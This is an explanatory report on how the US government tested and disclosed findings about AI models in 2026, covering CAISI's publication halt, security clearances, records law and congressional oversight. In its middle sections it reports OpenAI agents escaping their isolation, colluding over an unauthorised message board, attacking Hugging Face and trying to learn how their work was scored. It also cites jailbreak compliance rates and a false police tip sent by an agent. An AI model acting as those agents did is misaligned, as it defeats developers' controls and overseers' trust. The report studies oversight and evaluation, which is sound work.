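CAISI combined the results by treating the models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI fitted these values to all the results and put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model has an even chance. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two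 months.

Anyone with enough computing power could check much of this by downloading the model and repeating the public tests. The report gives the software and the limits on how much text each model could process. According to a note to the results, the 32 per cent for hacking is an estimate from part of the test. But two of the three widest gaps in the table come from private tests. Keeping tests private guards against training on the answers, but it meant that readers had to trust CAISI for those results.

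CAISI's first report of this kind, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the report showed "American AI dominates", so publication evidently served a political purpose too.

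NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model. All five reports on named models known to have appeared under the CAISI name are about Chinese models and include American models only for comparison. The centre had twice written up tests of models before their release, which it ran jointly with UK AISI, the British government's testing body. Both reports date from its time as the AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's list of its publications.

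According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI claimed in May 2026 took place under its agreements with developers, and some covered unreleased models. They probably don't include the reports on Chinese models, since CAISI is not known to have had agreements with those models' developers. Most of what CAISI knew about American models was therefore not public even before anyone told it to stop publishing.

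### From April to November 2026

Much of what is publicly known about the halt comes from anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June, which Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Other details are on record.

In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but he left after four days. The reason is less certain, though some officials thought the White House had asked him to resign because of its feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

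The announcement of CAISI's May agreements with three developers later disappeared from its website. Outsiders can verify the removal, because a press-release service kept the text and NIST's list of the centre's publications on 4 June does not include it. The Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that White House officials ordered the removal while they were finishing Executive Order 14409.

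They are also the source for the June instruction. They said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order, though it could keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was "working closely together" and praised Cairncross, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

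Members of Congress treated the Journal's report as credible. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that CAISI's published findings helped other researchers and warned businesses about insecure Chinese models. His letter cites the Journal for the halt, so it is not independent confirmation.

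On 17 July, however, NIST released CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model. On 23 July it released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Either the instruction had an exception for Chinese models, officials relaxed it, or the Journal's sources had overstated it.

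Fall resigned between the two releases, on 20 July, three months into the job. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) but gave no reason, and Quartz (2026) reported that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST in June, took over as acting head.

On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. He asked for the "specific justifications" for the changes of leadership, the removal of the May announcement and the block on reports, with answers due by 1 September. Khanna wrote both that Fall had resigned and that the White House had ousted him, but there is little public evidence of an ousting. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models,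 although the President's AI Action Plan had directed it to do so "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report has no section on this, but neither does the DeepSeek report of 1 May, so the omission predates the June instruction and probably has another cause.

In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its duties still include "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities and studies of foreign influence, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the listed duties do not include publishing the results. In late November NIST's page still showed the July assessment of GLM-5.2 under news. The page is not a complete record of the centre's publications, because it omits the later Kimi K3 report, which CAISI updated on 12 August. But Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center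 for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) also found on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The same article reported a new claim by two anonymous former officials, who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the news agency's specific questions about the centre, and the article did not mention any answer to the questions from Congress.

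### Competing explanations

The halt may have been only a pause while officials carried out the order, as the Journal's sources described it. A pause would be reasonable, since officials choosing a secret threshold might not want a civilian office to publish scores from which others could guess it. But the framework was complete on 3 August, and regular publication did not follow. Officials could still have been working out how to use the framework, though nobody has said so.

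A contest between agencies explains the timing better. According to the article in Hindustan Times, the order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials resented it because it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a similar picture from July. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted model days before the government forced it offline, but its findings had little influence on the decision. The people describing the contest may have been taking part in it, which weakens this evidence.

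Real concern about security could also have led to the halt, since such reports can point attackers to a capable model. At first sight, the July reports fit this explanation poorly. In the Kimi K3 tests, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI published these results four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

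Perhaps officials worried more about revealing what American models can do. A report on an open-weight model reveals little because anyone can test the model, but few people outside government could test a restricted American one. Yet the GLM-5.2 report printed scores for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks, against 41 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. Six days later, the text of the Kimi K3 report gave only averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and didn't name them. The change may reflect a stricter policy or just the writers' preferences.

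Critics suspect political control and told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thought the administration was presenting model safety as a national-security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights. The removal of Burns and the informal reporting line make interference easier to imagine, but there is no public evidence that anyone changed a result. The GLM-5.2 report even contains some praise for the Chinese model, which resisted hijacking (hidden instructions that divert a model from its user's task) better than other open-weight models.

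CAISI may simply have become too weak to publish much. It had lost staff, and its acting head was also running NIST. An office in that position could go on publishing nothing even if nobody renewed the June instruction. The contest between agencies probably explains why publication stopped in June, but it is much less clear why the halt lasted into November.

### Could closeness to the White House help?

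Some observers quoted by the Associated Press said the new arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs both. No law requires officials or companies to act on its findings, but a director with regular access to the President's staff might at least get a hearing before they made a decision. In Britain, UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

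The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer put it at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and said the British budget was almost six times as large. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told lawmakers in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of legislation to establish the centre in law, thought it needed close to $100 million a year.

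White House support could therefore help, but Congress controls the centre's funding. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June, would raise that funding only to $20 million, the most that a House budget ceiling allowed. The bill would also write the centre's present work into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish the centre. A closer relationship with the White House offers no legal protection and may end when the people involved leave.

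### What remained public

NIST continued to publish on how to test AI. In August it invited comments on a draft method for organisations to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The draft may help companies test models, but it contains no government findings about any model.

NIST's July evaluation platform does test models, but a different division from CAISI runs it, according to NIST's road map (2026). Participation is voluntary. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and all involve analysing images. Even if NIST publishes every score, readers will learn nothing from them about hacking or weapons.

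DualChem is closer to CAISI's old subject. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale AI developed it with the centre under a 2025 agreement, and the government chose the field. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and published the benchmark in October, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. They usually answered even when they identified that a question might have a harmful use. Scale withholds the test data, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

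DualChem therefore gives the public some evidence about dangerous capabilities, but a company produced the results. Scale's head of policy said that analysing them and deciding policy was up to the government. Neither DualChem nor the new platform replaces an official assessment of a named model. Security staff at a small hospital can learn from the Kimi K3 report that a particular Chinese model could attack weakly defended networks on its own. They have no comparable report on the latest American models, which did considerably better in the same tests.

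## Which experts are left outside, and what can they still find out?

Few official reports describe what the government has learned about American models, and a specialist who wants to know more cannot apply for a security clearance alone. According to the *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most background investigations, an employer must first decide that an employee needs classified information for work on a classified contract. The government then investigates the employee and decides whether to grant the clearance. Federal agencies sponsor their own staff.

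The employer also needs approval. Under the federal contractor rules in the eCFR, officials must find that an organisation's access would meet a legitimate government need. An approved employer may sponsor only its own employees and consultants, and recruits who have accepted a written job offer. It may not use the procedure to build "a cache of cleared employees". Experts whom nobody will sponsor have no decision to appeal, whereas people whom DCSA turns down can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

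Clearances also take months. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives government-wide averages for the fastest 90 per cent of cases. In the first three months of 2026, these took 148 days from start to finish at the level that includes Top Secret, against a target of 75, and 85 days at the level that includes Secret, against a target of 40. The averages include a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), and contractors tend to wait longer. The fastest 90 per cent of contractors' Top Secret cases averaged 227 days in late 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance?* (2026). DCSA has since begun to count every case, and ClearanceJobs gives an average of 243 days on that basis, more than half of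 them spent on the decision after the investigation.

Waits for clearances may lengthen again. DCSA's backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

All these waits are much longer than the government's 30 days with a covered model, so NSA testers who wanted an outside opinion on a puzzling result would usually have to choose among people who already held clearances. Officials can grant temporary eligibility while an investigation continues, but only to citizens, and it doesn't guarantee access to the most sensitive material.

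### The citizenship rule

According to RAND's *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, an applicant must normally be a US citizen. In rare cases, a foreigner can get a Limited Access Authorization if a particular government contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. According to the eCFR, this authorization doesn't cover Top Secret information, intelligence information or Restricted Data. It also excludes information that another government supplied or that officials have not approved for release to the person's own country. A British engineer might in principle use one to read a Secret test log. But because the NSA is an intelligence agency, much of its benchmark may count as intelligence information.

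The rule excludes a large part of the AI field, though the available figures don't show exactly how large. The most direct evidence on citizenship is in the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), which found that non-citizens earned nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates in the United States.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31 per cent took their first degree in the United States, 27 per cent in China, and 11 per cent each in India and Europe. Some of those with foreign degrees were probably already US citizens, and others have had time to become citizens. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in this group, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Naturalised citizens are eligible for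 clearances, although DCSA lists extensive overseas activities among the common causes of delay.

The companies depend on immigrants too. All 11 researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

As a rough illustration, suppose half of the people qualified for a testing team are non-citizens and a company forms teams of five without regard to nationality. Only about one team in 32 would consist entirely of citizens, and about one in 32 would have no citizens. The company could therefore nearly always find a team member eligible under the rule to read a classified result, but that person could seldom discuss it with the whole team.

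### What the excluded groups know

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) lists people who would probably not learn the government's threshold, including developers without clearances, many security specialists at infrastructure companies, academics, journalists and civil-society groups. Several of these groups know things that the testers may not.

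People who trained a model can sometimes explain behaviour that puzzles others. In July 2026, during internal tests at OpenAI, agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been taking assignments from one another. An OpenAI researcher told outside investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this behaviour. An NSA tester who saw the same behaviour on a classified network would have no obvious way to learn about the training, unless an employee who knew about it had a clearance or the tester could describe the problem without revealing classified information.

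Academics who study measurement are good at finding faults in tests. The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Anyone who uses a published test can allow for such a flaw. If three or four of the ten tasks in the invented water-utility test were impossible, a model would have to complete six of the remaining six or seven to reach the threshold. The test would then miss some dangerous models, and nobody without access to the tasks could point this out. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, described another weakness to the Associated Press. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can overlook a huge mistake the agent made while booking it.

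Independent evaluators can compare models from several companies, and some have thought about what to ask when a model misbehaves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a set of questions for such investigations before it looked into the Hugging Face attack.

Staff who defend power stations and water utilities know whether a simulated network resembles a real one and how long repairs take when a plant can't shut down. They could advise the NSA on whether a short head start is useful. They also have a better route to classified material than most outsiders, because the Department of Homeland Security may clear people at private companies and other non-federal bodies to share cybersecurity information.

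That programme might cover a state official who protects networks, but it is less clear that it would cover one who enforces consumer law. State and local authorities are often the first to encounter harm from AI. The Associated Press mentioned an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, an incident that a benchmark of hacking ability would not predict.

A clearance might be of little help to specialists in civil rights and consumer protection, because the classified benchmark does not cover their subjects. Secrecy hinders them less than the lack of official inquiry into those subjects. They know how automated decisions can go wrong in lending, hiring and policing, and much of their evidence comes from complaints and court records. Hickok criticised the order for leaving out privacy and civil liberties, even though the government would get early access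 to systems trained on data about ordinary people.

### Access by agreement with a developer

A developer may show its own records to people without clearances, and OpenAI did so after the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's research systems. On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms for an investigation by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and describes the conditions they worked under.

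The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They spoke at some length with nine researchers. The company gave them 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning.

The investigators got most of the transcripts only because they had noted in an earlier draft that their evidence was incomplete. OpenAI had first supplied about 285, which it selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the draft, it invited them back and provided almost 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators estimated that they then had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

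The investigators could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators also could not search the company's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data.

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had added one of them, on whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had occurred, how well the safeguards worked and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. A regulator would probably want answers to all of these.

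Even so, the public learned a great deal from the report. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them had joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be to find out how OpenAI's software would score their work.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. It also cut some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

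METR's dependence on good relations with AI developers was a subtler constraint. The investigators acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. They also had far more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

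OpenAI published its own report the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed some things. METR wants future investigators to have more access than its own staff did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, thought the law should compel companies to give investigators such access and editorial independence after serious incidents.

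In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to having outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, work within it. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators might notice a problem before it became an incident, whereas METR's investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack. But the Associated Press pointed out that the companies can still limit evaluators' access or stop using them. The same is true of the auditors whom companies are to hire under the White House Accord.

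People without any such agreement must rely largely on what developers publish. The main document is usually the system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests, their results and the model's safeguards. A card can contain a lot about dangerous capabilities, and nobody needs a clearance to read it. However, the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish.

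The test set-up can also change what a score means. For the July tests, OpenAI turned off the filters that restrict GPT-5.6 Sol's use for hacking. A score from such a test indicates what the model can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get it to do. If a card also gives results with the filters on, outsiders can try to reproduce those on the public version.

### What cleared experts give up

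A specialist who obtains a clearance accepts restrictions that outlast the work. The usual nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, binds the signer for life unless the government releases them in writing. People who see the most closely held intelligence material sign a further agreement to submit writing that touches on it for prepublication review. Officials may require cuts before anyone without authorisation sees the draft.

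Writers who skip the review can be penalized even if their text reveals no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not argue in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits. For AI researchers, the delay caused by review may matter more than the cuts, since a paper about a model's abilities can be out of date within months.

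DCSA also subjects cleared people to continuous vetting, with automated checks of their records and a new questionnaire every five years. Some researchers may dislike this, but the effect of a clearance on what they can say in public is the greater professional drawback.

Suppose a professor has publicly estimated that Finch, an invented model, could seize a water utility's pumps. She then joins a government review and reads the NSA's score for Finch. If a journalist asks whether she still believes her estimate, an honest answer may hint at the score. Declining to answer may also hint at it if she has talked freely about other models. Her colleagues without clearance can keep speculating because they haven't seen the score.

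METR's investigators were better placed in this respect because they could name the company, publish numbers and describe the limits of their evidence, which let other specialists criticise their methods. They gave up control over some details but can still take part in the debate about the incident.

### How much of the evidence is open?

How much outsiders can contribute to a decision about regulation depends heavily on what the proposed rule concerns.

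| Question for a regulator | Evidence available without a clearance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How well can an open-weight model hack? | Anyone with enough computing power can test it | Results on the government's secret tasks |
| How well can a restricted American model hack? | The developer's system card; sometimes, tests by outsiders under an agreement | The government's score; full logs |
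| Do companies keep their agents under control? | Developers' incident reports; the METR and Redwood investigation | Training records; incidents that nobody has disclosed |
| Do AI products harm consumers or discriminate? | Complaints, court records and tests of public products | Companies' internal data |
| Is the government's threshold in the right place? | Very little | The threshold, the tasks and the reasons for choosing them |

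For most of these questions, much of the relevant evidence is public or held by developers, who could release it without asking the NSA. Someone who wants a law on incident reporting, for example, can make a strong case from the Hugging Face reports alone. Outsiders have much less evidence about restricted models, and they depend for it on companies that have an interest in the result. Commercial confidentiality therefore keeps more from outsiders than classification does, at least outside cybersecurity and weapons.

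The threshold is the clearest exception. Outsiders can debate whether there should be one, what should happen when a model crosses it and whether 30 days is long enough. They can't usefully argue for lowering it from six successes to five, because they don't know that the number is six or what counts as a success.

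## What can the public, Congress and the courts require the agencies to disclose?

Under American law, people who want to know how the government judges AI models can comment on proposed rules, attend some official meetings, request records and sue. Congress can demand documents and order audits. These methods are unlikely to reveal the secret test tasks or the threshold, but some of them could reveal other material officials have withheld, including the August framework.

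### Comments on proposed rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and explain its final choice. Courts have also expected agencies to publish the technical studies they rely on, since nobody can usefully criticise data they haven't seen. If the Commerce Department proposed to ban the release of any model that completes six of the ten invented attacks on water utilities, it could keep the tasks classified, but it would have to defend the threshold of six in public. A specialist in measurement could then point out how often a mediocre model would complete six by luck.

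The Act makes an exception to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function". Courts tend to consider what the rule does rather than which department wrote it, so an NSA rule would not qualify merely because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. A threshold for choosing which models to study in order to defend military networks probably would qualify. A rule about what private companies may sell to the public looks much more like ordinary commercial regulation, even if it is made for national security reasons.

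The exception may never matter here, because the framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The Act's procedure applies to rules that bind people, and agencies can issue guidance and statements of policy without it. The Act does not cover the President's own orders. The clause that stops officials from turning the framework into a licensing requirement protects developers from compulsion, but it also means that officials do not have to ask for the public's opinion.

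However, courts do not always accept an agency's description of what it has done. In 2003 a federal appeals court treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding regulation because the release barred pesticide makers from relying on certain studies of human subjects. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites that case in a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. If officials began to punish developers who declined a review, a developer could similarly argue that the framework had become compulsory in practice. The developer would need evidence of the pressure, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill might not want to sue.

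### Open meetings and the commission on AI

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when officials take advice from a group that includes outsiders. The group must announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its papers, though officials may close a meeting to discuss classified material.

The closest precedent is a 2019 lawsuit in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a non-profit research organisation, sought access to the records and meetings of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress established the commission in 2018 to advise on AI in defence, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. According to EPIC's page on the case, none of the commission's full meetings or working groups was open to the public in its first year.

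The Electronic Privacy Information Center won twice before the same judge in its suit against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. McFadden (2019), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, refused to dismiss the claims under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission had to process requests for records because Congress had made it an establishment of the executive branch, and therefore an agency, as Bloomberg Law's *‘Secret’ Artificial Intelligence Commission Subject to FOIA* (2019) explained. The government still disputed whether the commission had to meet in public. In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) held that one body could be subject to both the records law and the open-meetings law. The commission's members were not federal employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020),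 so it had to give notice of its meetings and open them to the public.

EPIC (2021) announced a settlement in July 2021, after the commission had delivered its final report, and credited the lawsuit with forcing the commission to hold public meetings. The public could watch the later part of the commission's work, but not the period when it chose its subjects.

The rulings may not help much with the Super Intelligence Force. One trial judge made them, so other judges need not follow them, and they depend on how Congress set up the commission. Trump created the force himself, and its members are officials; Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks only advise it. In 2005 an appeals court held, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders who join a committee's discussions do not bring it under the Act unless they have a vote or a veto. The present Director of National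 Intelligence leads the force, and the Act also lets the director exempt committees that his office sets up or uses if he finds that national security prevents them from complying.

The force has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for studies. The council is a more promising source of information because it has usually met in public, and its studies may be the part of the force's work that outsiders can follow most easily.

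### Requests for records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a foreigner, request records from a federal agency. The Act exempts some information, but the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The table applies the four most relevant exemptions to Finch, the invented model that completed seven of ten attacks.

| Exemption | What it covers | What officials might withhold about Finch |
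|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | The threshold, the command logs and the four tasks with unrepaired flaws |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | Almost anything about the NSA's part in the test |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from a company | The design of the model and the developer's own test scores |
| 5 | Internal advice before a decision | The analyst's memorandum in favour of a higher threshold |

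Moving tests from the Commerce Department to the NSA reduces public access even to unclassified information, because of Exemption 3. Under section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, no law can require the NSA to disclose its organisation, functions or activities. Courts have read this broadly, and the agency doesn't have to show that the information is classified or that releasing it would do harm. If CAISI wrote an unclassified summary of its own test of Finch, it would need some other ground for refusing a request. The NSA could withhold such a summary of its own test simply because it described the agency's activities.

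The NSA could also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records about a particular model. Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI submitted Astra for review would probably not prevent this, because courts generally look for an acknowledgement by the government itself. A requester may sue, and the judge may read the disputed records in private, but judges usually accept the agency's explanation if it is detailed and plausible.

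Hickok complained that the order of June 2026 offers no way to get the benchmark or its results through freedom-of-information requests. That is nearly right in practice, but the order can't repeal the Freedom of Information Act. The best target for a request is the August framework. It is final, unclassified and written by the government, so the Act's exemptions 1, 4 and 5 would be hard to apply to most of it. A request could go to the Treasury or CISA, though officials might still try to claim that the framework is a confidential presidential communication.

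### What Congress can learn

Members of Congress need no security clearance, because their access comes with their office. But the executive branch holds the documents and in practice decides which documents to show them. Their staff members need clearance, which also limits how much members of Congress can understand. A senator who reads a test log in a secure room may need an aide to explain whether seven successes out of ten are meaningful, and an aide who understands statistics may not be cleared.

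Some congressional committees receive more information than others. The National Security Act of 1947 requires the executive branch to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and these committees have secure offices and cleared staff. The armed services committees also oversee the National Security Agency (NSA), as part of the Defense Department. The commerce committees, which would write much of any law on the sale of AI models, have no comparable right. House and Senate rules reserve seats on the intelligence committees for members of the appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and judiciary committees, but not for members of the commerce committees. The members who know most about the NSA's tests may therefore have little part in writing commercial regulation.

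A closed briefing informs members of Congress but restricts whom they can tell. If officials tell the commerce committees that the AI model Finch can seize control of a water utility's pumps, members can take that into account when they vote. But they aren't allowed to tell voters why they voted that way, or ask a professor without clearance whether the test behind the claim was any good. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can still discipline them, and an agency may tell them less next time.

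Officials may fail to explain a decision even when the law requires them to. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, he had to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they were inadequate. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The omission became public only because Anthropic sued. Executive Order 14409 imposes no such duty to explain. Hickok pointed out that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes on Congress's behalf.

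However, the auditors can act even if the order gives them no role. The law already entitles them to most agency records, some of them hold clearances, and they can publish an unclassified version of a secret report. At a committee's request, they could examine whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every developer and whether repeated tests give the same result. They would have more power to obtain records from NIST, CISA or the Treasury than from the NSA, because they cannot sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence. They also have no general power to inspect a developer's own records.

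Congress can change the rules agencies follow as well as question them. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. If such a law required a civilian agency to set test standards by regulation, the agency would normally have to publish a proposal and accept public comments, so mandatory testing could be more open than the current voluntary scheme.

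Bills on AI may be more likely to pass as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. Congress used one of these acts to create the AI commission that EPIC sued, and an earlier one to create a power that Hegseth used against Anthropic. The appropriations committees could also attach a reporting requirement to new money. The research service noted that the order relies on money Congress had already approved, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for its clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

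The elections of November 2026 affect who can use these powers, though not who may read classified material. The majority in each chamber controls its committees' hearings and subpoenas. Representative Ro Khanna was in the minority when he wrote to the Commerce Department about CAISI in August, so he could ask for answers but not compel them. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill the old one has not passed by then must start again.

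### How judges handle secret evidence

Federal judges need no clearance, although their clerks and the lawyers in a case normally do. The government can ask a judge to read classified evidence without showing it to the other side, which may get only an unclassified summary. In some cases the government can keep evidence out of court as a state secret, even if this ends the lawsuit. Either way, the judge loses the help of an opponent who knows the subject and wants to find mistakes in the government's evidence.

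Before the government applies a damaging official label to an organisation, it must normally notify the organisation, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and allow a written reply. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out these requirements in cases about alleged terrorist groups and, in August 2026, the Chinese company Hesai. An urgent need can justify applying the label first. The requirements do not cover classified evidence, so the government may have to do very little for a company if nearly all of the evidence is classified.

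A case about the NSA's threshold may never reach a judge. A researcher who wants to know the threshold has suffered no legal injury unless an agency has refused a request for records. A developer whose model is covered can still release it, so there may be no penalty to challenge. The two disputes about Anthropic got further, or could have, because the government restricted what the company could do.

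### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The company also shut out Americans, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality.

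The government did not publish the directive, its reasons or its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* judged that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about computer chip sales to China, but never one as broad as this. The Act is also a slightly awkward fit, because the reported concern was hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic said that officials were worried about a jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities.

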